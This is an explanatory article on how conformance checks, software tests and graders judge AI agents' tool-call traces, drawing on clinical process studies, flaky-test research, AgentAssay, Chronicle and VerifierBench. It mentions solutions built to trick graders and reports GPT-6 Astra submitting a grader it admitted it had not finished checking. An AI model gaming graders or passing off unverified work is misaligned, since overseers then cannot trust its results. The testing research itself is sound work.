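Rinner, Helm and colleagues (2018) ran into a similar problem with real data in *Process Mining and Conformance Checking of Long Running Processes*. They compared the follow-up care of 1,023 melanoma patients at the Medical University of Vienna with a guideline that schedules check-ups over ten years. Their software's default penalties were 2 for a missing visit and 3 for a visit that did not belong in the model. When a patient returned after a long gap, the penalties for the missed visits added up to more than the penalty for one wrong visit, so the algorithm classed the valid return visit as wrong. The longest gap in the data was 19 visits, so the team set the penalties to 1 and 20 to prevent this.

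They also set the cost of one added event, which marked a patient as lost to follow-up, to 0 so that it would not weigh too heavily on fitness. If a patient came more than once in a period for which the guideline schedules one visit, they merged the visits into one, so the extra visits did not lower fitness. The team noted that an analyst interested in such "over-compliance" could keep the visits separate.

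Even with sensible costs, a low fitness score is weak evidence that something went wrong. In *Control-flow anomaly detection by process mining-based feature extraction and dimensionality reduction*, Vitale, Pegoraro and colleagues (2025) plotted the fitness of a log that contained only normal traces, and a high percentage of them scored below 0.75. They attribute the poor record of fitness thresholds mostly to noisy data and low-quality models. Their method keeps more detail from the alignment, such as how often each activity caused a mismatch. This detail would at least distinguish an added lookup from a missing identity check.

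### Rules instead of permitted paths

A Petri net or flowchart describes the paths that a worker may take, and anything outside them is a deviation. A declarative model states rules and allows whatever they do not forbid. Maja Pesic, Helen Schonenberg and Wil van der Aalst presented the best-known system of this kind, Declare, in 2007. Three of its rules are useful here:

- Precedence(a, b) allows b only if a has happened earlier.
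- Response(a, b) requires b at some point after every a.
- Chain response(a, b) requires b as the very next step after every a.

Declare can also limit how often an activity happens. The first three rows below show the shop's three requirements as Declare constraints. The last row replaces the response constraint with its stricter form.

| Rule | Run A | Run B | Run C | Run D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
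| Precedence: identity check before any refund | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| Exactly one refund | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Response: confirmation at some point after each refund | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Chain response: confirmation immediately after each refund | Fail | Pass | Fail | Fail |

Together, the precedence, response and one-refund constraints accept run A and reject every faulty run, which none of the four sequence-matching rules in the previous section could do. They don't restrict checking the refund history or looking up the order a second time, so an agent can do both without failing. Chain response rejects run A because the agent re-read the order between paying the refund and confirming it, but accepts run B, in which the agent never checked the customer's identity. Chain response makes sense if a delay or an intervening step could do harm, but it forbids every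 check between the two steps.

A specification written as rules can still penalise extra checks. Rehse and colleagues describe software that derives rules from a workflow diagram. If the diagram shows an activity once, with no loop, the derived rules can include a limit of one execution. If the shop's four-step diagram produced that limit, run A would fail because it looked up the order twice. A developer has to decide which limits the task needs.

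The rules also have gaps. Any earlier call to `verify_identity` satisfies the precedence rule, even if it returned a mismatch, because the rule requires only that the call took place. The rules allow any action the developer forgot to forbid.

Rule-based checking is the most common approach in *Data-Driven Guideline Adherence in Data Representation and Compliance Measurement*, a 2026 scoping review of how researchers measure whether doctors follow guidelines. Some of the reviewed studies also weight each deviation by clinical significance. Without weights, a trace's fitness depends only on the number of rules it breaks. With the shop's three rules, run A scores 1 and each faulty run scores 0.67, so skipping the identity check and paying twice lower the score equally.

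### Justified deviations in hospitals

Hospitals have prescribed procedures, detailed records and reviewers who can judge whether a departure made sense. In *An approach to automatic process deviation detection in a time-critical clinical process* (2018), Yang, Sarcevic and colleagues coded videos of 95 resuscitations of injured children at a trauma centre. They compared a random 24 of these with a workflow model that drew on expert knowledge. The software reported 573 deviations among 1,099 activities, and 73% of those deviations were false alarms.

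Some of the alarms came from gaps between the model (which the team calls "work as imagined") and normal practice ("work as done"). Others came from mistakes in coding the videos or from limits of the algorithm, so the 73% doesn't measure how often doctors were right to depart from the procedure. After the researchers fixed all three problems, detection accuracy rose from 66.6% to 95.2% on 20 further cases, and to 98.5% in testing.

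Fixing the model removed many false alarms, but the repaired system still treated some unexpected actions as errors. It found 1,060 deviations in the 95 cases, which it classed as 538 errors of commission, 294 omissions and 228 scheduling errors.

Global Family Doctor's *Medical exceptions to quality measures are usually justified* (2010) summarises a study by Stephen Persell and colleagues in which doctors could record a medical reason for not following one of 16 quality measures for chronic disease and prevention. Over seven months the doctors recorded 650 exceptions, 36 of which gave no medical reason. A panel of reviewers judged 93.6% of the remaining 614 appropriate, 3.1% inappropriate and 3.3% uncertain.

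This is good evidence that a trained person who departs from a procedure and gives a reason is usually right. It is weaker evidence about extra checks, because these exceptions mostly excuse care that the doctor did not give. Agents also have no such record of good judgement when they omit steps. Each case in the study took under five minutes to review, but the panel had to review 65 cases for every change in a patient's care.

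A record can also omit work that someone did. *Effects of a computerised guideline support tool on child healthcare professionals' response*, a trial on suspected child abuse, compared case records with a survey. The records almost never mentioned a required risk assessment, yet all 49 survey respondents reported making one. They may have assessed the risk without writing it down, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. The trial also found higher adherence than earlier research that had not allowed for valid reasons to skip a step.

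### Deviations associated with harm

Other hospital studies support stricter conformance. Ieraci, Eberg and colleagues (2022) followed 10,187 patients in Ontario who had surgery for Stage II or III colon cancer (*Development of population‐level colon cancer pathway concordance measures and association with survival*). They used two scores to compare each patient's care with a recommended sequence of tests, consultations and treatment. The first counted only the recommended events that took place, so added events could not lower it. The second, a variant of the Levenshtein edit distance, penalised both missing and added events.

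On the refund example, the count would give run A a perfect score and run B 0.75. The Levenshtein variant, which divides the number of changes by the length of the longer sequence, would give run A 0.67 and leave run B at 0.75.

Both scores were associated with survival, and the one that penalised additions had the stronger association. The table shows the adjusted hazard ratio for death per 10% increase in each score. A ratio of 0.64 means a 36% lower rate of death.

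| Cancer stage | Count of recommended events | Score that also penalises additions |
|---|---|---|
| Stage II | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Stage III | 0.85 | 0.78 |

Almost all patients received the recommended diagnostic tests, and most of the discordance in that phase came from additional events. This is the strongest evidence here for counting added steps, because they helped predict who would die, but it does not show that extra tests harmed anyone. Doctors order more scans and consultations when a case is difficult or a patient deteriorates. Ieraci and colleagues adjusted for age, other illnesses, cancer stage and emergency visits, but an observational study cannot rule out that explanation. They also allowed some repetition, counting up to three endoscopies or gastroenterology consultations and two abdominal CT scans as consistent with the pathway.

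Missing steps are easier to connect with possible harm than added ones. *Clinical evaluation of a computer-assisted decision support and documentation system* (2026) describes a clinical trial of *TraumaFlow*, software that suggested actions to doctors during 30 trauma resuscitations. The teams neither carried out nor discussed 47% of its 74 recommendations. The most frequent omission was tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, in 10 cases where the patient potentially needed it. But the evaluators considered 16% of the recommendations inappropriate for the case, so a grader that required all 74 would have penalised some correct decisions.

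People can follow a model more closely without slowing down. *Effects of the application of a checklist during trauma resuscitations*, a systematic review, covers a study by Kelleher and colleagues of six tasks at the start of trauma care. Their model required the team to deal with the airway, breathing, circulation and neurological state in that order. After the hospital introduced a checklist, average fitness rose from 0.80 to 0.91, and the share of resuscitations that followed the model fully rose from 26.1% to 59.4%. The teams also completed tasks nine seconds faster on average. The model enforced an order that matters medically, much as the shop requires an identity check before a refund.

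### Alignment as a training reward

All these studies score work after it is done. Lee and colleagues instead used alignment as a reward in training, so the score changes how the model behaves. Their system, TACReward, compares the model's reasoning with that of a more capable teacher model on the same mathematics problem.

A separate language model first labels each reasoning step with one of 20 activities, including checks such as "Check Validity", "Verify With Example" and "Recheck Original Question". An algorithm then turns the trained model's sequence of labels into a small workflow model, and the system aligns the teacher's trace with it. This reverses the usual roles, so a log move marks a step that the teacher took and the trained model left out, while a model move marks an extra step by the trained model. Each adds a penalty of 1 by default.

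The reward is the harmonic mean of alignment fitness and precision. Precision falls when the workflow model allows behaviour that the teacher's trace does not contain. The proof above does not apply directly, because the algorithm can build loops and optional branches even from one trace. The system adds this reward to the rewards for a correct answer and the right format.

The effect varied across four training methods tested on a model with 7 billion parameters. With GSPO, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 17.2 to 30.7, calculated from the individual results (the paper gives 32.5). With PPO, an older method, the average fell from 22.3 to 20.8. Using less accurate teachers made little difference to most scores. Lee and colleagues conclude that the structure of the teacher's reasoning is useful even when its answer is wrong.

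They also trained the model with each half of the reward alone. Training on fitness alone produced longer reasoning, while training on precision alone led the model to take fewer steps and use fewer kinds of activity, which they describe as becoming "conservative". That word could mislead, since a model that avoids unlisted steps may be less careful. Precision alone still gave a higher average score than fitness alone (26.7 against 24.3), and the two together gave the highest.

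This shows that a reward for conformance can change how many steps a model takes, and that whether it takes more or fewer depends on what the reward penalises, but it does not show that such a reward makes a model less cautious. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy, response length and entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about its next word. They did not report whether the steps that disappeared were checks, or whether the trained model caught fewer of its own mistakes. The task involved no tools and no records to re-read. Also, if the teacher model checked its work, the reward would favour a student model that did the same.

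Their proposal for future work is closer to the refund shop example. Where a procedure is well defined, they suggest replacing the teacher with a reference trace written from domain knowledge, such as the standard steps a credit analyst follows to assess a loan. At the default costs, checking the applicant's income a second time would then add as much to the alignment cost as skipping a prescribed step.

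## What flaky and brittle software tests show about false alarms

An ordinary software test can also fail when nothing is wrong with the program, and developers have measured how often this happens and how it affects their work. A flaky test passes on some runs and fails on others even though the code hasn't changed. A brittle test gives consistent results but starts failing after a harmless change.

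An exact-match test of an agent can be flaky or brittle, depending on how often the agent makes extra checks. If the refund agent checks the refund history in one run out of ten, a test that requires the four-call reference sequence will fail about one time in ten, even with the same model and instructions. If the next version of the agent checks the history in every run, the test becomes brittle and will fail every time it is rerun.

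### How common flaky tests are

In 2014, Luo and colleagues classified the causes of flaky tests in 51 Apache open-source projects. *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?* (2026) summarises those causes as race conditions (where the result depends on which of two simultaneous operations finishes first), external dependencies and tests that depend on stored state. *Test Flakiness' Causes, Detection, Impact and Responses* (2022), a review of research and practitioners' writing, includes a cause closer to the refund example. The program's output is valid but falls outside the range allowed by the test's assertion, the line that states what must be true for the test to pass.

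Estimates of how common flakiness is vary with what researchers count. In *Cost of Flaky Tests in Continuous Integration*, Leinen, Elsner and colleagues cite reports from Microsoft and Google that 4% to 16% of tests involve some flakiness and that 1.5% of test runs are flaky. An earlier study, cited in *Is this Build Failure Related to my Patch?*, looked at Travis, a service that runs a project's tests automatically. It found that 18% of test suite runs failed and that 13% of those failures, or a little over 2% of all runs, were flaky.

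A flaky failure can still reveal a real fault. One software practitioner interviewed for *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies* (2021) described a test as flaky when the feature it tested was failing at random. An agent that skips the identity check in one run out of twenty would also make its test flaky, and each of those failures would be correct.

### What false alarms cost and how developers respond

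Leinen and colleagues examined up to five years of records from a commercial project with about 30 developers and a million lines of code. The developers spent at least 2.5% of their productive time on flaky tests: 1.1% investigating failures, 1.3% repairing the tests, and 0.1% building tools to monitor them. When a test failure stopped the automated pipeline, investigating it manually cost $5.67 on average, while an automatic rerun cost at most two cents.

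The company responded by rerunning failed tests up to five times instead of once. It also logged every flaky failure, and developers reviewed the worst tests each week. Over the next five months, 4.8% of test suite runs contained a flaky failure that the old policy would not have identified as flaky. The logging matters because a passing rerun does not show where the fault lies.

Google and SAP have also relied heavily on reruns. Another response is to quarantine a flaky test, which means ignoring its result so that it no longer blocks anyone's work. Quarantine is risky because a flaky test can still catch real faults. Leinen and colleagues cite a case study in which flaky tests were good at revealing faults unrelated to their flakiness. If no other test covers the same code, those faults can reach customers.

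False alarms also change how developers see testing. *Understanding Flaky Tests* (Eck, Castelluccio and Palomba, 2019) surveyed 121 developers, and the vast majority considered flakiness a significant problem. Developers reported that it could affect schedules and their trust in the test suite. In *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies*, seven participants reported that flaky tests disrupted their automated pipelines. One had worked on a project whose tests failed for about five days at the start of every month because of a date-handling mistake. During those days, the developer could not tell whether new code had broken anything. Another participant warned that, in the worst case, developers write fewer tests to avoid the trouble.

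### Mocks, change detectors and snapshots

Brittle tests usually come from over-specification, meaning that the test requires details that do not matter to the user. Mock objects make this easy to do by accident. A mock is a stand-in for a real component, such as a payment service, which records every call the program makes to it. A test of ordinary refund software could compare the whole record with a list, here using Python's standard mock library:

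```python
shop = Mock()
refund_order(shop, "1001")

assert shop.mock_calls == [
    call.look_up_order("1001"),
    call.verify_identity("1001"),
    call.issue_refund("1001"),
    call.send_confirmation("1001"),
]
```

If a programmer later makes the software re-read the order after issuing the refund, the test fails even though every refund is still correct. Developers call this a change-detector test, because it repeats the steps of the code and fails when those steps change. The narrower assertion `shop.issue_refund.assert_called_once_with("1001")` fails on a double refund but not on added lookups. However, it also passes when the software skips the identity check, so the shop would need another assertion for that rule.

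The number of calls matters for a payment but rarely for a lookup. A developer who asserts that `look_up_order` is called exactly once is probably recording what the code did at the time rather than a requirement, since a second lookup doesn't harm the customer.

Snapshot tests over-specify in a similar way. They store the complete output of an earlier run, such as a web page or a data structure, and fail if the new output differs at all. Many snapshot tools let a developer accept all the differences with one command. This removes false alarms quickly, but a developer who has seen many harmless differences may accept a real fault along with them. A recorded list of an agent's tool calls is also a snapshot and carries the same risk.

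*Industrial Practice of LLM-Based Test Case Carving and Assertion Generation (Experience Paper)* (You, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes how ByteDance builds tests from selected parts of recorded network traffic. Engineers record the traffic while someone uses an app, for example to add a hashtag to their favourites. The recording also contains retries, logging and background refreshes, and replaying all of it would produce "long and brittle tests". A tool called NL2Test uses fixed rules to discard obvious noise, and a language model then matches the remaining requests to a written description of the scenario. The finished test makes only the requests the scenario needs and checks that the hashtag appears in the user's list.

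The tool reproduced the engineers' own test exactly in 42 of 51 scenarios and gave a usable draft in 50. In nine months of real use, engineers adopted 85.4% of the 3,196 tests it generated. The filter keeps any request it cannot confidently classify, because losing an important request is harder to fix than keeping an unnecessary one. The results show that engineers can work from a recording without requiring everything in it. However, they concern tests that send a fixed series of requests, so they don't show how well the method would separate an agent's useful checks from its required steps.

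Checking only the final result is the opposite mistake. *Automated Assertion Generation and Regression Testing for Machine Learning Notebooks* (2025) compares the two extremes for data-analysis code. Assertions on every intermediate value clutter the work with checks that mean little to the developer, while assertions on only the final outputs can miss faults in earlier steps.

### Tolerance bounds in machine-learning tests

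Machine-learning software can produce different results on each run because training and sampling involve random choices. Developers therefore write tests that use bounds, such as "the error must be below 0.1". If a bound is too tight, correct code can fail by chance, but loosening it can let faults through. Fixing the random numbers in advance would make each run identical, but it could hide faults that only other random values would expose.

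In *FLEX*, Dutta, Shi and Misailovic (2021) present a tool that sets the bound from observed results. In one example, a test of a sampling algorithm required a statistic to stay below 0.1, and it failed in 17 of 500 runs on unchanged code. The highest value they saw was about 0.15, but more runs could produce a higher one. A bound of 1.0 would hide real losses of accuracy. Using 100 runs and extreme value theory, which estimates how likely rare values are, they calculated that a bound of 0.2 would let correct code pass 99.9% of the time. A million further runs confirmed the estimate.

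The tool proposed fixes for 28 of 35 flaky tests, changing the bound in 19 cases and recommending reruns in nine. Dutta and colleagues submitted 19 fixes to developers, who accepted nine and rejected six, mostly because they preferred to repair the flakiness in their own way. The method assumes that the current code is correct, so if the code contains a fault, the new bound will allow for it.

FLEX reduces false alarms but does not measure which faults the test then misses. In *FASER*, Xia, Dutta and colleagues measured both false alarms and missed faults. They inserted small artificial faults into the code (mutation testing) and calculated how often each test caught them. They then searched for the bound that caught the most faults while correct code still passed at least 99% of the time.

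The table below shows the trade-off for a test of software that tries to fool image classifiers and similar models. The last column is the Youden index, calculated from the other two.

| Upper bound in the test | Correct code passes (tolerance) | Artificial faults caught (sensitivity) | Youden index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 84% | 95% | 0.79 |
| 0.29 | 99% | 88% | 0.87 |
| 0.50 (the developers' choice) | 100% of observed runs | 77% | 0.77 |

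The middle bound caught 11 percentage points more faults than the loosest one, with almost no increase in false alarms. A tighter bound caught another 7 points, but correct code would then fail about one time in six.

Xia and colleagues studied 87 tests and found that 23 had bounds that were clearly too loose. Tightening them raised the average share of faults caught from 36.35% to 52.11%. One of the original tests had caught no faults. When the researchers ran ten of the tightened tests 10,000 times each, correct code passed 99.88% of the time on average. Developers of one project said they had chosen loose bounds to avoid false alarms, because flaky failures had wasted their time, but nobody had measured how much less sensitive this made the tests.

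Tests of programs that use randomness need not be flaky. In *Software Testing Meets Bayesian Workflow* (2026), only 6 of 123 statistical tests of probabilistic programs were flaky in practice, and flakiness depended more on the program's complexity than on the property being tested.

A developer could use the same procedure for agents by collecting many valid runs and some with known faults, then choosing the pass mark that best separates the two groups. But this works only if valid runs score higher than faulty ones. In the refund example, F1 does not score them that way, so the developer would have to change what the test measures.

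### Fifty exact-match tests

Small rates of false rejection add up across a suite. Suppose the agent does every task correctly but adds a harmless read in 10% of runs. An exact-match test then passes 90% of the time. If a suite has fifty such tests and the extra reads occur independently, the chance that all fifty pass is:

0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005

The suite passes about 0.5% of the time, with an average of five false failures each time it runs. For it to pass 95% of the time, the agent could add a read in only about one in a thousand individual test runs.

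The tests may not fail independently. Parry, Hilton and Kapfhammer (2025) found in *Systemic Flakiness* that 75% of 810 flaky tests belonged to clusters that tended to fail together, with an average of 13.5 tests in each. An agent's tests share a model and usually a set of instructions, so their failures may cluster too. In the extreme case, the agent adds the read in all fifty tests or in none. The suite would then pass 90% of the time, but the other 10% of the time all fifty tests would fail, which would look like a serious fault.

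Reruns would remove most of these failures. With one rerun after each failure, a test fails only if the agent adds the read twice in a row, which happens 1% of the time. The suite then passes 61% of the time. With five reruns, it almost always passes.

Reruns let real faults through as readily as harmless reads. An agent that skips the identity check in 10% of its runs would also pass almost every time, because the test needs only one good run in six. Reruns make sense for ordinary software when the random failure probably has nothing to do with the latest change, but an agent's random behaviour is often what the developer needs to measure. Reruns can also cost far more than two cents. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates $5 to $15 for a complex run on a leading model, although the simpler runs in its own experiments cost about three cents each.

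### Repetition and biased assertions

Developers can instead run each test many times and compare pass rates, which helps separate a real change from luck. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, ran five models on BFCL, a benchmark of tool calling, with ten random seeds each. On tasks with several turns, scores varied by up to about 3% from the seed alone. A developer who compared single runs could easily mistake that for an improvement.

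Now suppose the old version of the refund agent adds a harmless read in 2% of runs and the new version in 20%. Both do every task correctly. The developer runs each version 100 times, and the results match those rates exactly. The exact-match test passes 98 runs of the old version and 80 of the new one, a difference of 18 percentage points. The standard error, which measures how much such a difference would typically vary by chance, is:

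√(0.98 × 0.02 / 100 + 0.80 × 0.20 / 100) ≈ 0.042

The difference of 0.18 is about four times its standard error of 0.042. Chance alone would very rarely produce a gap that large, so the developer can be confident that the versions behave differently. With 400 runs of each, the same gap would be more than eight standard errors. But the developer has established only that the new version reads more, and the agent has not become any worse.

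The reason is that repetition estimates the grader's pass rate, which depends on the grader as well as the agent:

Pass rate = (share of valid runs × tolerance) + (share of faulty runs × (1 − sensitivity))

More runs bring the estimate closer to this number, but they don't narrow the gap between this number and the share of valid runs. Every run of the new version is valid, but the tolerance is 80%, so the estimate settles at 80% instead of 100%. Repeating the test reduces random noise, but it also makes the result of a biased assertion look more certain.

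Liu and colleagues also found that putting the conversation history into the model's own message format, instead of pasting it into a single message, raised scores by about 6% to 8%. This effect of the test set-up is systematic, so averaging over more seeds would not remove it. How large such errors are in real agent benchmarks, and what happens when developers train on them, are separate questions.

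### AgentAssay's statistical regression tests

AgentAssay, a testing framework, applies this kind of statistics to agents. It runs a test many times, calculates a confidence interval (a range of plausible pass rates), and compares that range with a required rate. The verdict is Pass if the whole range is at or above the required rate, Fail if the whole range is below it, and Inconclusive otherwise. In one of Bhardwaj's examples, an agent passes 45 of 50 runs (90%) against a requirement of 85%. The interval runs from about 79% to 96%, so the verdict is Inconclusive. With the same pass rate over 200 runs, the verdict is Pass.

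The new version of the refund agent shows what happens with a biased grader. It does every task correctly, but exact matching passes only 80% of its runs. With the same formula and the same 85% requirement, the verdicts would be:

| Runs | Passed by exact matching | 95% confidence interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 40 | 67% to 89% | Inconclusive |
| 100 | 80 | 71% to 87% | Inconclusive |
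| 200 | 160 | 74% to just under 85% | Fail |

AgentAssay's release gate sends inconclusive results to a person and blocks failures automatically. In this case, after the second hundred runs, the gate would block the release automatically instead of sending the result to a person.

When comparing two versions, the framework reports a regression only if the drop in pass rate is statistically significant and at least as large as a minimum the developer sets. With a minimum of 10 percentage points, a rise in harmless reads from 2% to 8% of runs would not count as a regression, however many runs the developer made, but a rise from 2% to 20% would.

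The grader determines whether an added read affects the pass rate. Bhardwaj defines a grader as a function of the task and the final output, and such a grader would pass run A. However, the paper's sample configuration for a ticket-routing agent also lists a maximum of five steps as an expected property, and run A would exceed that limit.

Bhardwaj notes that when a language model grades an agent, the results mix the grader's errors with the agent's, and recommends fixed rules where possible. Fixed rules remove the grader's random errors, but a rule that requires an exact match still makes a systematic error.

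AgentAssay also has a test that doesn't use the pass rate. It turns each trace into a behavioural fingerprint of 14 numbers, which include how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and what the run cost. It then tests statistically whether the average fingerprints of two versions differ. Given enough runs, an added check should trigger the test, because the check changes the mix of tools and the length of the trace. The test doesn't measure whether the change was an improvement, and the paper uses the word "regression" for a change in tool use that leaves the pass rate the same.

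The fingerprint test detected 86% of behavioural changes in the paper's main table (79% elsewhere in the text). Pass-or-fail testing detected none, because every pass rate in the experiment stayed at 100%. The 86% measures sensitivity to change, and there is no evidence that the changes did any harm. Bhardwaj left experiments with deliberately introduced regressions for a later version of the paper. A fingerprint alarm is therefore a poor reason to block a release, though it is useful as a prompt to read some traces.

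### Chronicle's cut-point replay

Chronicle, the tool for reproducing agent failures, avoids most of the randomness by reusing a recorded run. The developer marks the points where the agent calls the model or a tool, or chooses a route, and Chronicle records the input and output at each. In cut-point replay, some of these points run live with new code while the rest return their recorded outputs. A developer can replay a past failure up to the faulty step, run the repaired step live, and see whether the repair works.

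In one incident, a trading agent read an amount in dollars as a number of shares and sold about $190,000 of stock when the request was for about $1,000. The replay test repeats the model's original request and runs the trading tool live, so it fails with the old tool and passes once the tool has a cap that blocks the sale. A test that used recorded outputs for everything, as a heavily mocked test does, would return the bad sale with or without the cap. In all six of the benchmark's incidents, that kind of test failed both the faulty and the repaired code.

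*Chronicle* also reports a mutation study with 192 altered versions of the repaired tools. Cut-point tests caught 51, and none of the 141 they missed allowed the original unsafe action. Of those 141, 110 behaved the same way on the recorded input, and the other 31 changed details such as a status label, which the assertions were designed to ignore. The tests also still passed with all 30 harmless rewordings. These results don't measure tolerance for added tool calls, and the incidents used a simulated model.

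A separate safeguard in Chronicle catches added calls. Chronicle returns the first recorded output for the first call to a tool, the second for the second call, and so on. If the agent calls a replayed tool more or fewer times than in the recording, the replay stops with an error. Suppose the shop has recorded the four-call refund and then runs a new model live against the recorded tools. Run A stops with an error at the second order lookup, if not before, because the recording contains only one. Run B causes an error because it never calls the identity check, and run C does because it makes a second refund. Run D makes each call once, so the safeguard doesn't detect that the order is wrong. Any-order matching that allows no extra calls gives the same four results.

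The result depends on what the developer chooses to run live. If the order lookup runs live, the agent can repeat it freely. If the refund-history tool is not marked, calls to it also run live and are not counted. If the model's outputs come from the recording, the model cannot add a check, so any new check has to come from the surrounding code.

The error also means something different from a failed assertion. *Chronicle* treats a changed count as a sign that the recording is out of date and the team should record the run again. That is reasonable for run A, but re-recording run B would store the missing identity check as expected behaviour unless someone read the trace first.

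## How often graders reject valid work

More runs cannot correct a biased grader, so the size of the bias in practice matters. Researchers have measured it by giving graders solutions known to be valid and by re-examining runs that a benchmark had marked as failures. They found many false rejections, by both human-written and model-written graders. Extra checks account for few of the documented false rejections, partly because most of these graders do not assess the steps an agent took.

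In the refund example, a grader might reject valid work because the confirmation gives the amount as "5.00 USD" instead of "$5", because the agent issued the refund through a permitted tool that the grader didn't anticipate, or because the agent also checked the refund history, as in run A. A grader that checks only the result can still reject valid work over its format, but it can't penalise an extra check.

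### VerifierBench

In *VerifierBench*, Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested how well 19 language models write graders for agent tasks. Each model received the instruction and environment an agent would get, and wrote a program that passes or fails any attempt at the task. The researchers then ran each program on solutions its model had not seen.

The 222 tasks come from six existing benchmarks and involve tool calls, changes to records, or software patches. Of the 4,993 hidden solutions, 1,566 are valid: one reference solution per task, 840 cosmetic variants, and 504 solutions that use another implementation or path. The other 3,427 are invalid, including 798 attempts to trick the grader.

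The models' graders accepted between 21.1% and 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected between 79.2% and 96.3% of invalid ones. Every model was less accurate on valid solutions than on invalid ones. The table shows five of the 19 models, including the highest and lowest result in each column.

| Model that wrote the graders | Valid solutions accepted (tolerance) | Invalid solutions rejected (sensitivity) | Balanced score |
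|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% | 62.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% | 53.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% | 52.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 65.5% | 79.2% | 44.8 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% | 10.6 |

The balanced score is calculated from the other two columns:

Balanced score = tolerance + sensitivity − 100

This is the Youden index on a scale of 100, with small differences due to rounding. A grader that fails everything scores 0. Both percentages are averages over tasks, so each task counts equally, however many hidden solutions it has. A grader that crashes or runs out of time on a solution gets no credit for it, whether or not it was valid.

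Similar balanced scores can hide large differences in the errors graders make. Kimi K3 and GPT-5.6 Terra have almost the same score, but Kimi K3's graders accepted about 14 more of every 100 valid solutions and caught about 13 fewer of every 100 invalid ones.

Acceptance rates also depended on the kind of task. On average, the models' graders accepted 79.2% of valid solutions to tool-call tasks, 40.2% for software patches and 27.7% for changes to records. On tool-call tasks, eight of the 19 models accepted valid solutions more reliably than they rejected invalid ones.

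Most false rejections came from graders that failed every solution to a task, valid or not. For each of the nine models that Yin and colleagues examined in detail, these graders produced 87.9% to 96.0% of the false rejections. In a separate batch of 222 graders by GPT-6 Astra, 68 failed everything and accounted for 515 of the batch's 552 false rejections. Tests on solutions with known faults would not reveal this problem, but testing each of the 68 on a single valid solution would have.

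Because these graders reject even reference solutions, their overall acceptance rates are a poor measure of how well they tolerate variation. With the counts for all 19 models pooled, the graders accepted 54% of reference solutions, 55% of cosmetic variants and 50% of solutions that used another implementation or path. The last figure is only slightly lower, so unusual solutions were not the main reason for rejection. The comparison is rough because tasks have different numbers of each kind of solution.

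### The omitted read-only query

One of the all-reject graders failed valid work because of a harmless lookup. The task comes from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, and the grader's author was GPT-6 Astra working in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The failure happened in four steps:

1. The task asks an agent at a bank to submit a card application and record a closure reason. The agent's list of permitted tools includes `get_user_dispute_history_7291`, a read-only query.
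2. GPT-6 Astra gives its grader a list of allowed tools, in order to block unrelated changes to the bank's records. It leaves the dispute-history query off the list.
3. The grader receives a valid solution that includes the query, and rejects it as an "Unrelated or unsupported mutation", although the query changes nothing.
4. The rejection comes before the grader has replayed the solution in the simulated bank, so the grader never compares the final records with what the task required.

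All nine valid solutions to the task contained the query, and the grader rejected all nine. A second GPT-6 Astra grader, for a related banking task, omitted the same query and rejected another nine valid solutions.

GPT-6 Astra had tried to test the first grader before submitting it. It wrote a solution that it expected to pass, but the solution didn't use the dispute-history query, so the test could not have revealed that the query was missing from the list. The test failed anyway because GPT-6 Astra had used all 20 of the code runs that models were allowed per task in the simulated environment, so the grader could not replay the solution. The model acknowledged that it had not finished checking whether valid solutions would pass, and submitted the grader.

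A larger allowance might have turned the failed test into a pass, but the fault would have remained. The allowance did not affect the nine later failures, because the final evaluation had a separate one.

When GPT-6 Astra ran in Claude Code with a higher reasoning effort setting, its balanced score fell by 1.3 points. It exceeded the allowance on 98 of the 127 tasks that had one, up from 21.

### Other faults in the generated graders

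Self-tests missed some faults even when they ran properly. In one task, the agent had to fix a bug in Django, a Python web framework. GPT-6 Astra wrote two graders for this task in different set-ups and tested both with correct patches to `query.py`. One grader also rejected any patch that edited a file named `__init__.py`, although the task allowed such edits. All four hidden valid patches edited a file with that name, so this grader rejected them all, while the other accepted them all. Both graders rejected all ten invalid patches, so the extra restriction didn't catch any that the other grader missed.

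Yin and colleagues call this "confirmatory self-testing", because the tests contain only solutions that the grader's rules already allow. More tests of the same kind would not have helped. Adding invalid patches would not have helped either, because a grader can reject them for the wrong reason.

The researchers read the code of 16 faulty graders and traced 119 false rejections to conditions that the task did not impose. The table regroups the researchers' categories by cause.

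| Cause | Example | Graders | False rejections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong format | Accepting a currency only as an ISO code | 5 | 35 |
| Unanticipated path | Rejecting edits to a permitted source file, or permitted calls made by the user | 6 | 39 |
| Added read-only call | Rejecting the dispute-history query | 2 | 18 |
| Misread task | Not counting headphones as an office item | 3 | 27 |

Read-only calls account for 15% of these 119 rejections, which involve only 90 different solutions. That is not an estimate of how common the fault is, because Yin and colleagues chose the graders to explain failures they had already seen, and nearly all the code came from one model. The researchers identified causes by reading the code, without removing each condition to see whether the solution would then pass.

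The query is also not strictly an extra check, because the benchmark's own reference solution, one of the nine valid solutions, includes it. The grader's list omitted it, and a grader with the same list would still reject an agent that added the query on its own initiative.

The scores in the main results come from one set of graders per model, without significance tests, and depend on the benchmark's labels being right.

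### CORE-Bench and METR's tasks

Human-written graders also reject valid work. In CORE-Bench, an agent gets the code and data from a scientific paper and must reproduce particular results. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95% after researchers fixed faults in the grading and tasks and gave the model a less constrained scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools).

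Most of the increase came from the new scaffold, which alone raised the score from 42% to 78%, according to *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from the benchmark's developers. The developers then checked the answers by hand, marked eight tasks as correct that the grader had failed, and removed one task because its data was no longer online. These corrections added the last 17 points. The agent still failed two tasks, compared with the eight that the grader had wrongly rejected.

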